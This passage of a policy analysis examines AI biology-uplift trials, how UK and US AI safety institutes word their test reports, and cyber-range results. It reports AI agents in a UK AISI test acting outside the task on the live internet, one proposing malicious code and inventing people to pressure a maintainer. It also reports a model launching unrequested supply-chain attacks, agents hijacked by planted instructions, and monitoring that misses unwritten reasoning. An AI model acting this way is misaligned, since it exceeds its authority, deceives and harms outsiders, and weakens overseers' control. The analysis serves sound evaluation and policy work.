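The trial's timing also limits what it shows about current models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the paper came out. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

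### A fourfold gain on computer tasks

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and exercises in programming laboratory equipment. On the virology test, accuracy was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a test about human pathogens, it was 41.3% with models and 10.4% without.

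The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a person with 5% accuracy has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from about 5% to over 17%. The gain is large, but "4.16 times more accurate" is wrong, and it appears in the abstract, where most people will look for a number. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, criticises Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for leading his newsletter's coverage with the figure, but also calls it an accuracy improvement.

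The post also argues that the novices' competence remained low in absolute terms. That is a weak objection, because the tests are hard enough that experts do badly on some of them too. Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. However, "beginners with AI beat experts" would be an incomplete summary, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on several of the same tests.

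Another claim in the abstract departs further from the data, because it treats not mentioning difficulty as reporting little of it. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite safeguards. According to the body of the paper, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, and the suggested questions for those comments did not mention safeguards. *Novice Uplift?* adds, reasonably, that many of the tasks were too innocuous to trigger refusals.

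The sample is also smaller than the number of tasks suggests. Ten people without scientific backgrounds completed six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical training, did the programming and long virology tasks, usually one each.

### Why the results can all be right

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 12 teams | Written attack plans | 3.30 out of 9 with models, 3.52 without |
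| OpenAI (2024) | 100 people | Written answers on stages of an attack | Gains of 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Questions and programming | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic also found notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons. Earlier laboratory studies were rare, according to Hong and colleagues, and were either very small (ten participants or fewer), short, or both.

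The most important difference between the two 2026 trials is how much the person had to do. On a written test, a novice can give the question to a model and copy the answer. On those tests, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices contributed little and sometimes overruled a correct answer. In a laboratory, the participant has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get more help. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

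Internet access was also less useful in Zhang's trial, at least on the virology test, because SecureBio had removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Novices with only the internet were bound to do badly on the remaining questions, and a low score in the comparison group increases the ratio between the groups' scores.

One of Zhang's own results supports this explanation. On the long virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the group without models scored 58% against 53% for the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Once people had the right document, a model added nothing measurable. (The researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.)

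The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. Participants with models ordered materials for DNA assembly sooner than those without, but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate. How much a participant used a model did not predict success at growing cells. Participants may have needed more than the four hours of training they received, so more practised users might gain more from a model than these participants did.

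So a model can greatly improve a beginner's written answers without making much difference to what the beginner can finish in the laboratory in eight weeks. Officials worried about written advice should look to Zhang's trial, and those worried about untrained people making viruses should give more weight to Hong's.

### From ability to risk

Even a precise laboratory result would measure only ability, and risk also depends on who would use that ability. In his master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang, who did not work on the uplift trial, proposes that evaluators specify six things about an attacker before they test a model: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

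Hong's participants are not typical attackers by that standard. Half of them came from biological fields but had little practical experience, and they had a fully stocked laboratory that they did not have to build, pay for or hide. Most real beginners would do worse. But a real group could divide the work, hire someone with experience and take longer than eight weeks.

An attack also has more stages than the trial did. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and fails if any stage fails.

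| Chance at each stage | Chance of completing the attack | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% | |
| 90% at one, 50% at four | 5.6% | 1.8 times |
| 60% at all five | 7.8% | 2.5 times |

A model that greatly improves performance at one stage adds less to the danger than a model that helps slightly at every stage. An evaluator who tested only the first stage would report a very large gain for the model in the second row and a small one for the model in the third, and would wrongly conclude that the first of these was more dangerous. A modest ratio per task, like Hong's 1.42, could therefore matter more than it seems to if it applied at every stage.

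A stage that the model can't help with limits the attack's overall chance of success. If attackers have only a 2% chance of getting a necessary material, the whole attack can't succeed more than 2% of the time, however good they become at the other stages.

Multiplying average success rates can also mislead, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at others. In the internet group of Hong's trial, 14 people assembled the DNA correctly and 9 produced the virus. Multiplying those two success rates gives an estimate of fewer than two people succeeding at both, but five did. Such a large underestimate matters because governments should worry most about the most capable attackers.

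The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If ten groups try the invented attack independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% if each has a 3.1% chance and 55% if each has a 7.8% chance. With twenty groups at the original 3.1%, it is 47%, so a model could add considerably to the risk by leading more people to try. Uplift trials don't measure whether models have this effect, because the researchers set the goal. In the computer trial, people with models were more confident than people without them on every set of tasks, and both groups were overconfident. Greater confidence might encourage attackers to begin or lead them to waste months on a plan that doesn't work.

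Safeguards such as refusals and monitoring limit how much help an attacker gets from a model, but as James Zhang explains, someone who downloads an open-weight model can disable them. Defences such as DNA order screening work whichever model the attacker used. Suppose a model has raised the chance of success at every stage of the invented attack to 60%. New defences would have to stop about 60% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed to bring the overall chance of success back down from 7.8% to 3.1%.

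### How much evidence precaution needs

Sceptics object that claims about biological risk go well beyond what measurements like these support. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on two threat models, language models helping with information and planning, and specialised biological tools helping to create new agents. They judged the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that AI tools at the time did not pose an immediate risk. They wanted researchers to state how the harm would come about and then test that account rigorously. On the gap between benchmark scores and hands-on skill, Hong and colleagues cite *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk of Developing Bioweapons?* by Ho and Berg (2025).

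Hong's trial strengthens this case, because models that had beaten expert virologists on written tests did not visibly increase the number of beginners who finished. A sceptic can also complain that people who expect danger tend to explain away every null result by pointing to newer models. That reply is often correct, but if people made it after every trial, no trial could count as reassurance.

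The opposing argument is that useful evidence may come too late. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. James Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. By the time officials could read the result, open-weight models about as capable as those in the trial may have been close to release.

A more precise trial would also need a lot of people and time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, researchers would need about 250 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 1.4 times that rate would take about 1,300 in each. Every participant would spend up to 156 hours in a laboratory. Measuring progress through individual steps would require fewer people, but it would be harder to tell what the result meant for a complete attack.

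Waiting for evidence from real attacks is worse. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing no attack in five years would fall only from 95% to 90%. A government that saw no attack in five years would learn almost nothing about which of the two rates was true.

For these reasons, some researchers want to shift the burden of proof. Zhang and colleagues write that governments and developers should either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger protections in place. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He is right about the typical small trial that finds no effect. But a high score on virology questions doesn't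 establish danger either, and large trials can at least put an upper limit on how much a particular model helps particular people.

Much of this disagreement is about which policy the evidence is meant to justify. Restricting a widely used model would block legitimate research, so it should require strong evidence, although the fact that open weights cannot be recalled is a reason to require less than usual. Screening DNA orders is much less burdensome and also protects against attackers who never use AI, so it requires little evidence about models. Sayash Kapoor, one of Peppin's co-authors, signed the June 2026 letter in favour of screening.

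## How the UK and US government institutes word their test reports

UK AISI and CAISI also publish some results from their own tests. In their reports, they usually compare a model with others and seldom say whether it is safe. Ministers and journalists who want to make a claim about safety have to infer it from the results themselves.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In November 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), published their first joint results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results for OpenAI's o1 followed a month later. For each model, the institutes issued a technical report and a short web post. The Sonnet post, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), gives a "snapshot" of the findings. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) contains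 the details, and its appendix describes how US AISI developed the language model that graded its safeguard tests. Few officials would read as far as the appendix, although a lenient or strict grader could change the results of those tests.

The word "joint" can also mislead. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Sonnet's abilities in biology, cyber and software, and of its safeguards. For biology, they published only the US results. A minister who said both governments had found something about Sonnet's biological abilities would credit the UK with a finding it never released. The o1 exercise covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that each institute again ran its own tests and that they worked together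 on methods and interpretation.

The institutes gave most results relative to other models. They compared Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison for o1. In the US tests reported in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), o1 solved 18 of 40 public security exercises (45%), while the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). An official could tell from this that o1 did somewhat better, but not whether solving 18 exercises is dangerous. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

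The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, soon drew the conclusion that the institutes had left out. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found "significant shortcomings" in Sonnet's results on both biology and safeguards, and said they raised alarming questions about AI safety. "Shortcomings" is a fair word for safeguards that testers can get around. But in biology, Sonnet did well on research tasks when it had the right software tools, which a drug company would want. Calling this a shortcoming assumes that the ability would mainly help attackers, which the tests did not examine.

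### The DeepSeek evaluation and Lutnick's statement

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's public announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, puts a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick above the list of findings.

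CAISI found that the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the US model solved over 20% more. Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The lead is real, though "dominates" is political language. He then went much further than the results by saying that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on "foreign AI" is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so its results can't be applied to models from France or South Korea. Even about DeepSeek, CAISI wrote only that its security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk".

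Some of the overstatement was in the list of findings itself. In one heading, NIST states that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models, but the evidence beneath it concerns only one US model, which was 35% cheaper on average. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, but it doesn't give the underlying rates. They could be 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would treat those cases very differently. The announcement does give both rates for jailbreaking, where DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests and the US models answered 8%.

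Journalists then mixed Lutnick's words with CAISI's. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* presented his verb "dominates" as the report's finding. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) wrote that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", a phrase from Lutnick's statement. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that DeepSeek's models were "slower" than some US rivals, although NIST's findings cover cost, not speed. The article did usefully mention that CAISI had run downloaded copies of the models instead of using DeepSeek's own service, which might have other filters.

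The cost finding in the institute's 2025 announcement soon went out of date. CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### Summary and small print in 2026

CAISI's report on V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers ability and cost but not risk. Its main finding is that the model lags behind the best US models by about eight months. In July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, and UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described AI agents that had acted against real people and organisations during a test.

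| Report | What it compares | Safeguards | Conclusion about risk | Limits in the summary | Limits only in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on DeepSeek, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models and four US models | Tested directly | Flaws "may pose a risk" | Agents were hijacked in a simulation | CAISI did not test DeepSeek's own service |
| CAISI on V4 Pro | V4 Pro and leading US models | Not stated | None | The lag is approximate | CAISI estimated the cyber score from a subset of tasks |
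| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 and leading US and Chinese models | Outer filters off for US models in ability tests, on in safeguard tests | None | "Probably" the best open model; jailbreaks by prompt only | CAISI did not check biology answers for accuracy |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Outer filters off for US models | It can attack small, weakly defended networks (body only) | Results are preliminary | The simulated network had no active defenders |
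| UK AISI on the incident | Two simulated networks, using seven models | Cyber filters off | The behaviour warrants attention | Few events, under unusual conditions | Some task prompts contained errors |

An average such as "eight months behind" can hide large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%. On difficult security exercises it scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. An official worried about hacking needs the security comparison. V4 Pro also looked much stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked ones that made the model look weak.

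The GLM-5.2 report makes it easier to see who is claiming what. In each section, CAISI presents its overall assessment, its test results and the developer's claims separately, and comments on the claims it disagrees with. For example, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models on coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below an older Anthropic model on a private test.

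Its summary is less complete on safeguards. It says that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than US models do. Only an appendix explains that the test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, "not accuracy", so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would have looked as permissive as one that gave correct answers. On cyber, the summary reports that the safeguards allow help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but it omits the favourable result that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests.

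The summary on Kimi K3 leaves out a more important result from the body of the report, that the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The summary says that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models and reached step 17, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This is probably what a minister responsible for small businesses most needs to know. UK AISI's one-line description on its website says only that Kimi K3 trails the leading US models.

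One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the attack needs to work only once, and the weights were due for release within days.

The summary also doesn't mention that UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers run around a model, to measure the most the models could do. The public can't normally use those versions. An attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and the public version of a US model would therefore find a smaller gap than the summary implies, and might find Kimi K3 more useful on some tasks because its own safeguards never stopped it.

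Even the institutes' own scores are hard to compare across reports. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of early July and 24% in the Kimi K3 report later that month. Neither report explains the difference.

A topic can also disappear from the reports without any change in the evidence. In November 2025, CAISI published results on censorship, finding that an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The three 2026 reports on Chinese models have no such results. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna sent the Commerce Department a letter asking why. He also complained that CAISI lacked permanent leadership, writing that one director had lost the post after four days (Khanna, 2026). A reader who noticed only that the censorship results had stopped might wrongly conclude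 that the models had become less censored.

### "The actions failed"

UK AISI's incident in July 2026 began as a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack. The institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst of these, an agent proposed malicious code for open-source software, then invented several people to press the software's maintainer to accept it.

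The figure "10 of 122 runs" is about 8%, but it combines runs from seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Even these separate rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules.

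Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, told The Indian Express that two models "took deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take". He added: "The actions failed. AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." He also said that the versions tested were not available to the general public.

Each of these claims has some support in the report, but together they are more reassuring than the report itself. UK AISI wrote that the most serious attempts failed and that it had found no resulting harm. It also wrote that some actions had limited real-world effects, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The malicious code failed because a human maintainer refused it. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

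The word "deliberate" makes the statement more alarming than the evidence supports in one respect, because UK AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

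The claim that "the versions tested aren't public" is accurate for the tested configurations, but it could easily lead a listener to think that the models were laboratory prototypes. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, and the public version differed in having its classifiers switched on. The claim also offers little reassurance to the strangers whom the agents contacted, since an agent can target people who have no access to the model.

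The British government has stated the limits of a UK AISI report before. Its press release on the institute's first report on AI trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that the report was neither a prediction nor "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". The release also said that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". After the July incident, that statement was true only of the earlier tests.

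### What Astra could do and what it tended to do

In September 2026 UK AISI reported on similar behaviour in a full simulation. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task.

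In an ordinary capability evaluation, the tester asks the model to attack and counts how often it succeeds. In this test, the model also had to choose to attack, so the result reflects both Astra's inclination to attack and its skill. UK AISI found that Astra completed attacks in about 29% of runs and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 6%. Those figures could arise if both models started an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. Astra would then be more skilled but no more inclined to attack. The same figures could also arise if the two were equally skilled and Astra tried nearly five times as often. An official would respond to greater skill by limiting what an agent can reach, whereas a greater inclination to break rules also suggests that something went wrong in training.

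OpenAI's own results seem to show the opposite. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, gives figures from one of OpenAI's simulations, in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra may well behave better than its predecessor in office work and worse in a hacking exercise, but "Astra is better behaved" and "Astra is more dangerous" both leave out the setting. Socket sensibly points out that OpenAI's results support the first claim only for the settings OpenAI tested.

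Switching the classifiers off is appropriate when testing a model's ability, but testing the public version better shows how the model tends to behave in public use. But developers use less restricted versions internally, and the July incident shows that testers do too, so UK AISI's result is relevant to both groups.

OpenAI also revised its system card for Astra to stress that its checks detect reasoning about grading and monitoring only when the model writes it down. If Astra suspected a test but didn't write that down, the checks would miss it.

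### Why the institutes avoid "safe" and "unsafe"

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The US institute works under similar limits. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the institute's new name, says the institute will establish "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Companies also gain from these arrangements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents its work with both institutes as a way to build public trust. A company that expected a public verdict of "unsafe" might decline the next test, or withhold the unfiltered version of the model that makes the test informative.

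This may help explain why CAISI warned of possible risks from DeepSeek while the joint reports on Sonnet and o1 drew no such conclusion. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI could not lose access to them. Politics is another possible explanation, since the president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the institute's duties now include ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They might be able to explain results to decision-makers more directly, but they might also face more pressure over how to word them.

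A political decision has already changed the institute's vocabulary. The US Department of Commerce says President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a legislator who reads that the government has tested a "super intelligence system" may take the phrase as a finding about the system's ability, when it is only the new official term for AI.

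Some results are also too sensitive to publish, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out could help an attacker choose which model to use. Officials with security clearance may receive more detail than the public.

The institutes have a good reason for restraint even without these pressures. A test alone can't settle whether a model is safe, since that also depends on how much harm a government will accept. If UK AISI had called Kimi K3 "safe" because it trailed the US models, it would have obscured the completed attack. Calling the model "unsafe" would have suggested that it could defeat a well-defended network, which the test didn't examine. Comparative findings also let different officials apply the same result to different decisions.

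The argument for institutes judging what their results mean is that ministers have to say something about them, and if the institute gives no judgement, someone who knows less about the test will. Lutnick did this when he concluded from DeepSeek's scores that foreign AI is dangerous. Rankings are an especially poor substitute for the institute's judgement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks, ahead of Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%, but an official cannot tell from this whether either score should cause concern.

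The second argument is stronger for officials who have to act, but it doesn't require the institutes to certify models. UK AISI and CAISI can answer narrower questions within their expertise, such as what kind of network a model can attack and what help it needs. They answered these questions for Kimi K3 in one sentence that stated the conditions, but left that sentence out of the summary.

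## From hacking exercises to claims about real cyberattacks

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network on its own. Within two weeks of the model's announcement, ministers and a regulator had cited the institute's tests in letters to British companies. The simulated network had no staff watching it and no alarms, but those companies needed to know what such a model could do to a real network, which may have both.

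### What a capture-the-flag score counts

A capture-the-flag exercise is scored only on whether the solver finds the hidden string. In the US tests of 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 45%, which was the share of 40 public exercises it solved. Every exercise counted equally, regardless of difficulty. A near miss earned no credit, and a solution that took hundreds of failed commands would have earned full credit.

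Models have improved greatly since then. UK AISI sorts its exercises into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to solve a puzzle rated at 12 hours of human work.

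These exercises leave out much of what a real attacker has to do. The organisers give the solver a target they know has a weakness, while an attacker has to choose an organisation and may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. The exercise usually ends when the solver finds the string. In a real attack, the first success may give access to one unimportant computer, and the attacker still has to reach something valuable. Nobody watches for intruders during the exercise, so the solver doesn't have to avoid detection, and nobody disconnects a machine or changes a password halfway through. The exercise also doesn't require the solver to cause harm, such as stealing customer records or stopping a factory.

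In one respect the exercises may be harder than real attacks. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two UK ministers to business leaders, says that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. A model that fails on an expert puzzle might still get into a company that hasn't updated its software for two years, so a low score is not much reassurance to a badly protected company. It is also hard to tell from a high score whether a model could get into a well-protected one.

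### The 32-step range

UK AISI says it built its cyber ranges because even expert-level exercises test "specific skills in isolation". One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven attempts that Mythos Preview didn't finish therefore averaged about 18 steps. The damage from an attack that stops there depends on which steps were completed, so 18 of 32 steps doesn't mean 56% of the damage. The attacker might have the company's most valuable data or nothing of use.

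Long attacks are hard because errors accumulate. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as one of UK AISI's expert exercises, and a single failure ended the attempt, a model with a 73% success rate would finish about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73³²). To finish 30% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 96% on each step. The steps in the range must therefore be easier on average than the expert exercises, or the model must often recover from its mistakes. Nobody could have predicted the range result from the exercise score.

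Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the test did not show how well it could attack the equipment. UK AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks.

The institute also stated the limits of the successful runs. It had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

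"Weakly defended" describes the real companies to which UK AISI thought the result applied. No one was defending the range itself, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which UK AISI posted the following month, calls the institute's simulated networks "undefended". A reader of only the April conclusion could easily think the model had beaten a weak defence.

### Three successes in ten attempts

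The May post gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals, calculated from the number of successes.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
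| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

With only ten attempts, the two ends of each interval are bound to be far apart.

An increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this adds to the case that it was better. UK AISI pointed out that such a jump can come from a later version of the same model, so a reader who knows only the name "Mythos Preview" can't tell which result applies.

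GPT-5.5's score also changed, from two completions in ten attempts in UK AISI's first report on the model, at the end of April, to three in the May post, which didn't explain the difference. The Decoder published *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* after the first report. "Matches" is fair, since both models averaged around 22 steps, but with so few attempts the test could miss a considerable difference between them.

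Whether the true success rate is 30% or 60% hardly matters for an undefended company. Even at 7% per attempt, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting in.

Defenders would change this calculation far more. Suppose a company's monitoring has a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, and catching it ends the attack. The chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. An attacker who had been caught once would also find it harder to try again. But a model might use quieter methods if alerts mattered, and UK AISI's test gave it no reason to. So nobody can calculate the completion rate against defenders from the rate without them. UK AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

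### "Substantially" and "incrementally"

City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* carried the first ministerial account of the test. It quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that researchers had found Mythos to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and the first to complete the institute's cyber range in full. Both claims were true, and compared Mythos with other models UK AISI had tested. Narayan later added that the range simulated a corporate network, but he did not say what the model could do to a real company. Few people outside computer security know what a cyber range is, and City AM described it as a way of letting the model go through systems and identify vulnerabilities. That description leaves out the takeover of the network and the absence of defenders.

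In their open letter of 15 April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They did not mention that Mythos had succeeded in three of ten attempts, what access UK AISI had given it, or that the exercise had no defenders. They also added a claim, based on other measurements, about how quickly capabilities were doubling.

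Six days later, the group director for infrastructure at Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them that UK AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities". In the next sentence, she called this "a clear escalation in capability". She also cited the ministers' letter, which had described the same test results as a substantial advance.

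UK AISI's post doesn't use the words "incrementally" or "substantially", but it gives some support for each. The institute reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag exercises, which test the exploitation of individual weaknesses, and this fits "incrementally". It also reported "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, which fits "substantially". The officials could have avoided the contradiction by naming the test they meant.

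The omissions did less harm than they might have because the ministers recommended measures that they said also protect against ordinary attacks, namely regular board discussions of cyber risk, a basic security certificate and a free warning service. UK AISI drew a similar conclusion from its results. If a model can take over small, badly protected networks, small companies should protect their networks better, regardless of what it can do to a bank. Companies with full-time security teams had more reason to ask about the lack of defenders in the exercises, but neither letter mentioned it.

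Jarvis (2026) made a different claim on 22 April in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, saying that "in testing" Mythos had autonomously found thousands of zero-day (previously unknown) vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Shortly afterwards he said that UK AISI had tested Mythos. His listeners might well have concluded that UK AISI's testing found the vulnerabilities, but UK AISI's post reports no such finding. Anthropic does make claims of this kind about its own work. By late May it said that Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 "candidate" vulnerabilities in open-source software, meaning possible flaws that someone still has to confirm are real and usable.

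Headlines varied in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* kept the most important condition, that the networks were weakly defended, but "end-to-end" is too strong for an attack that began with access to the network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in UK AISI's post.

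### How the Bank of England's account changed

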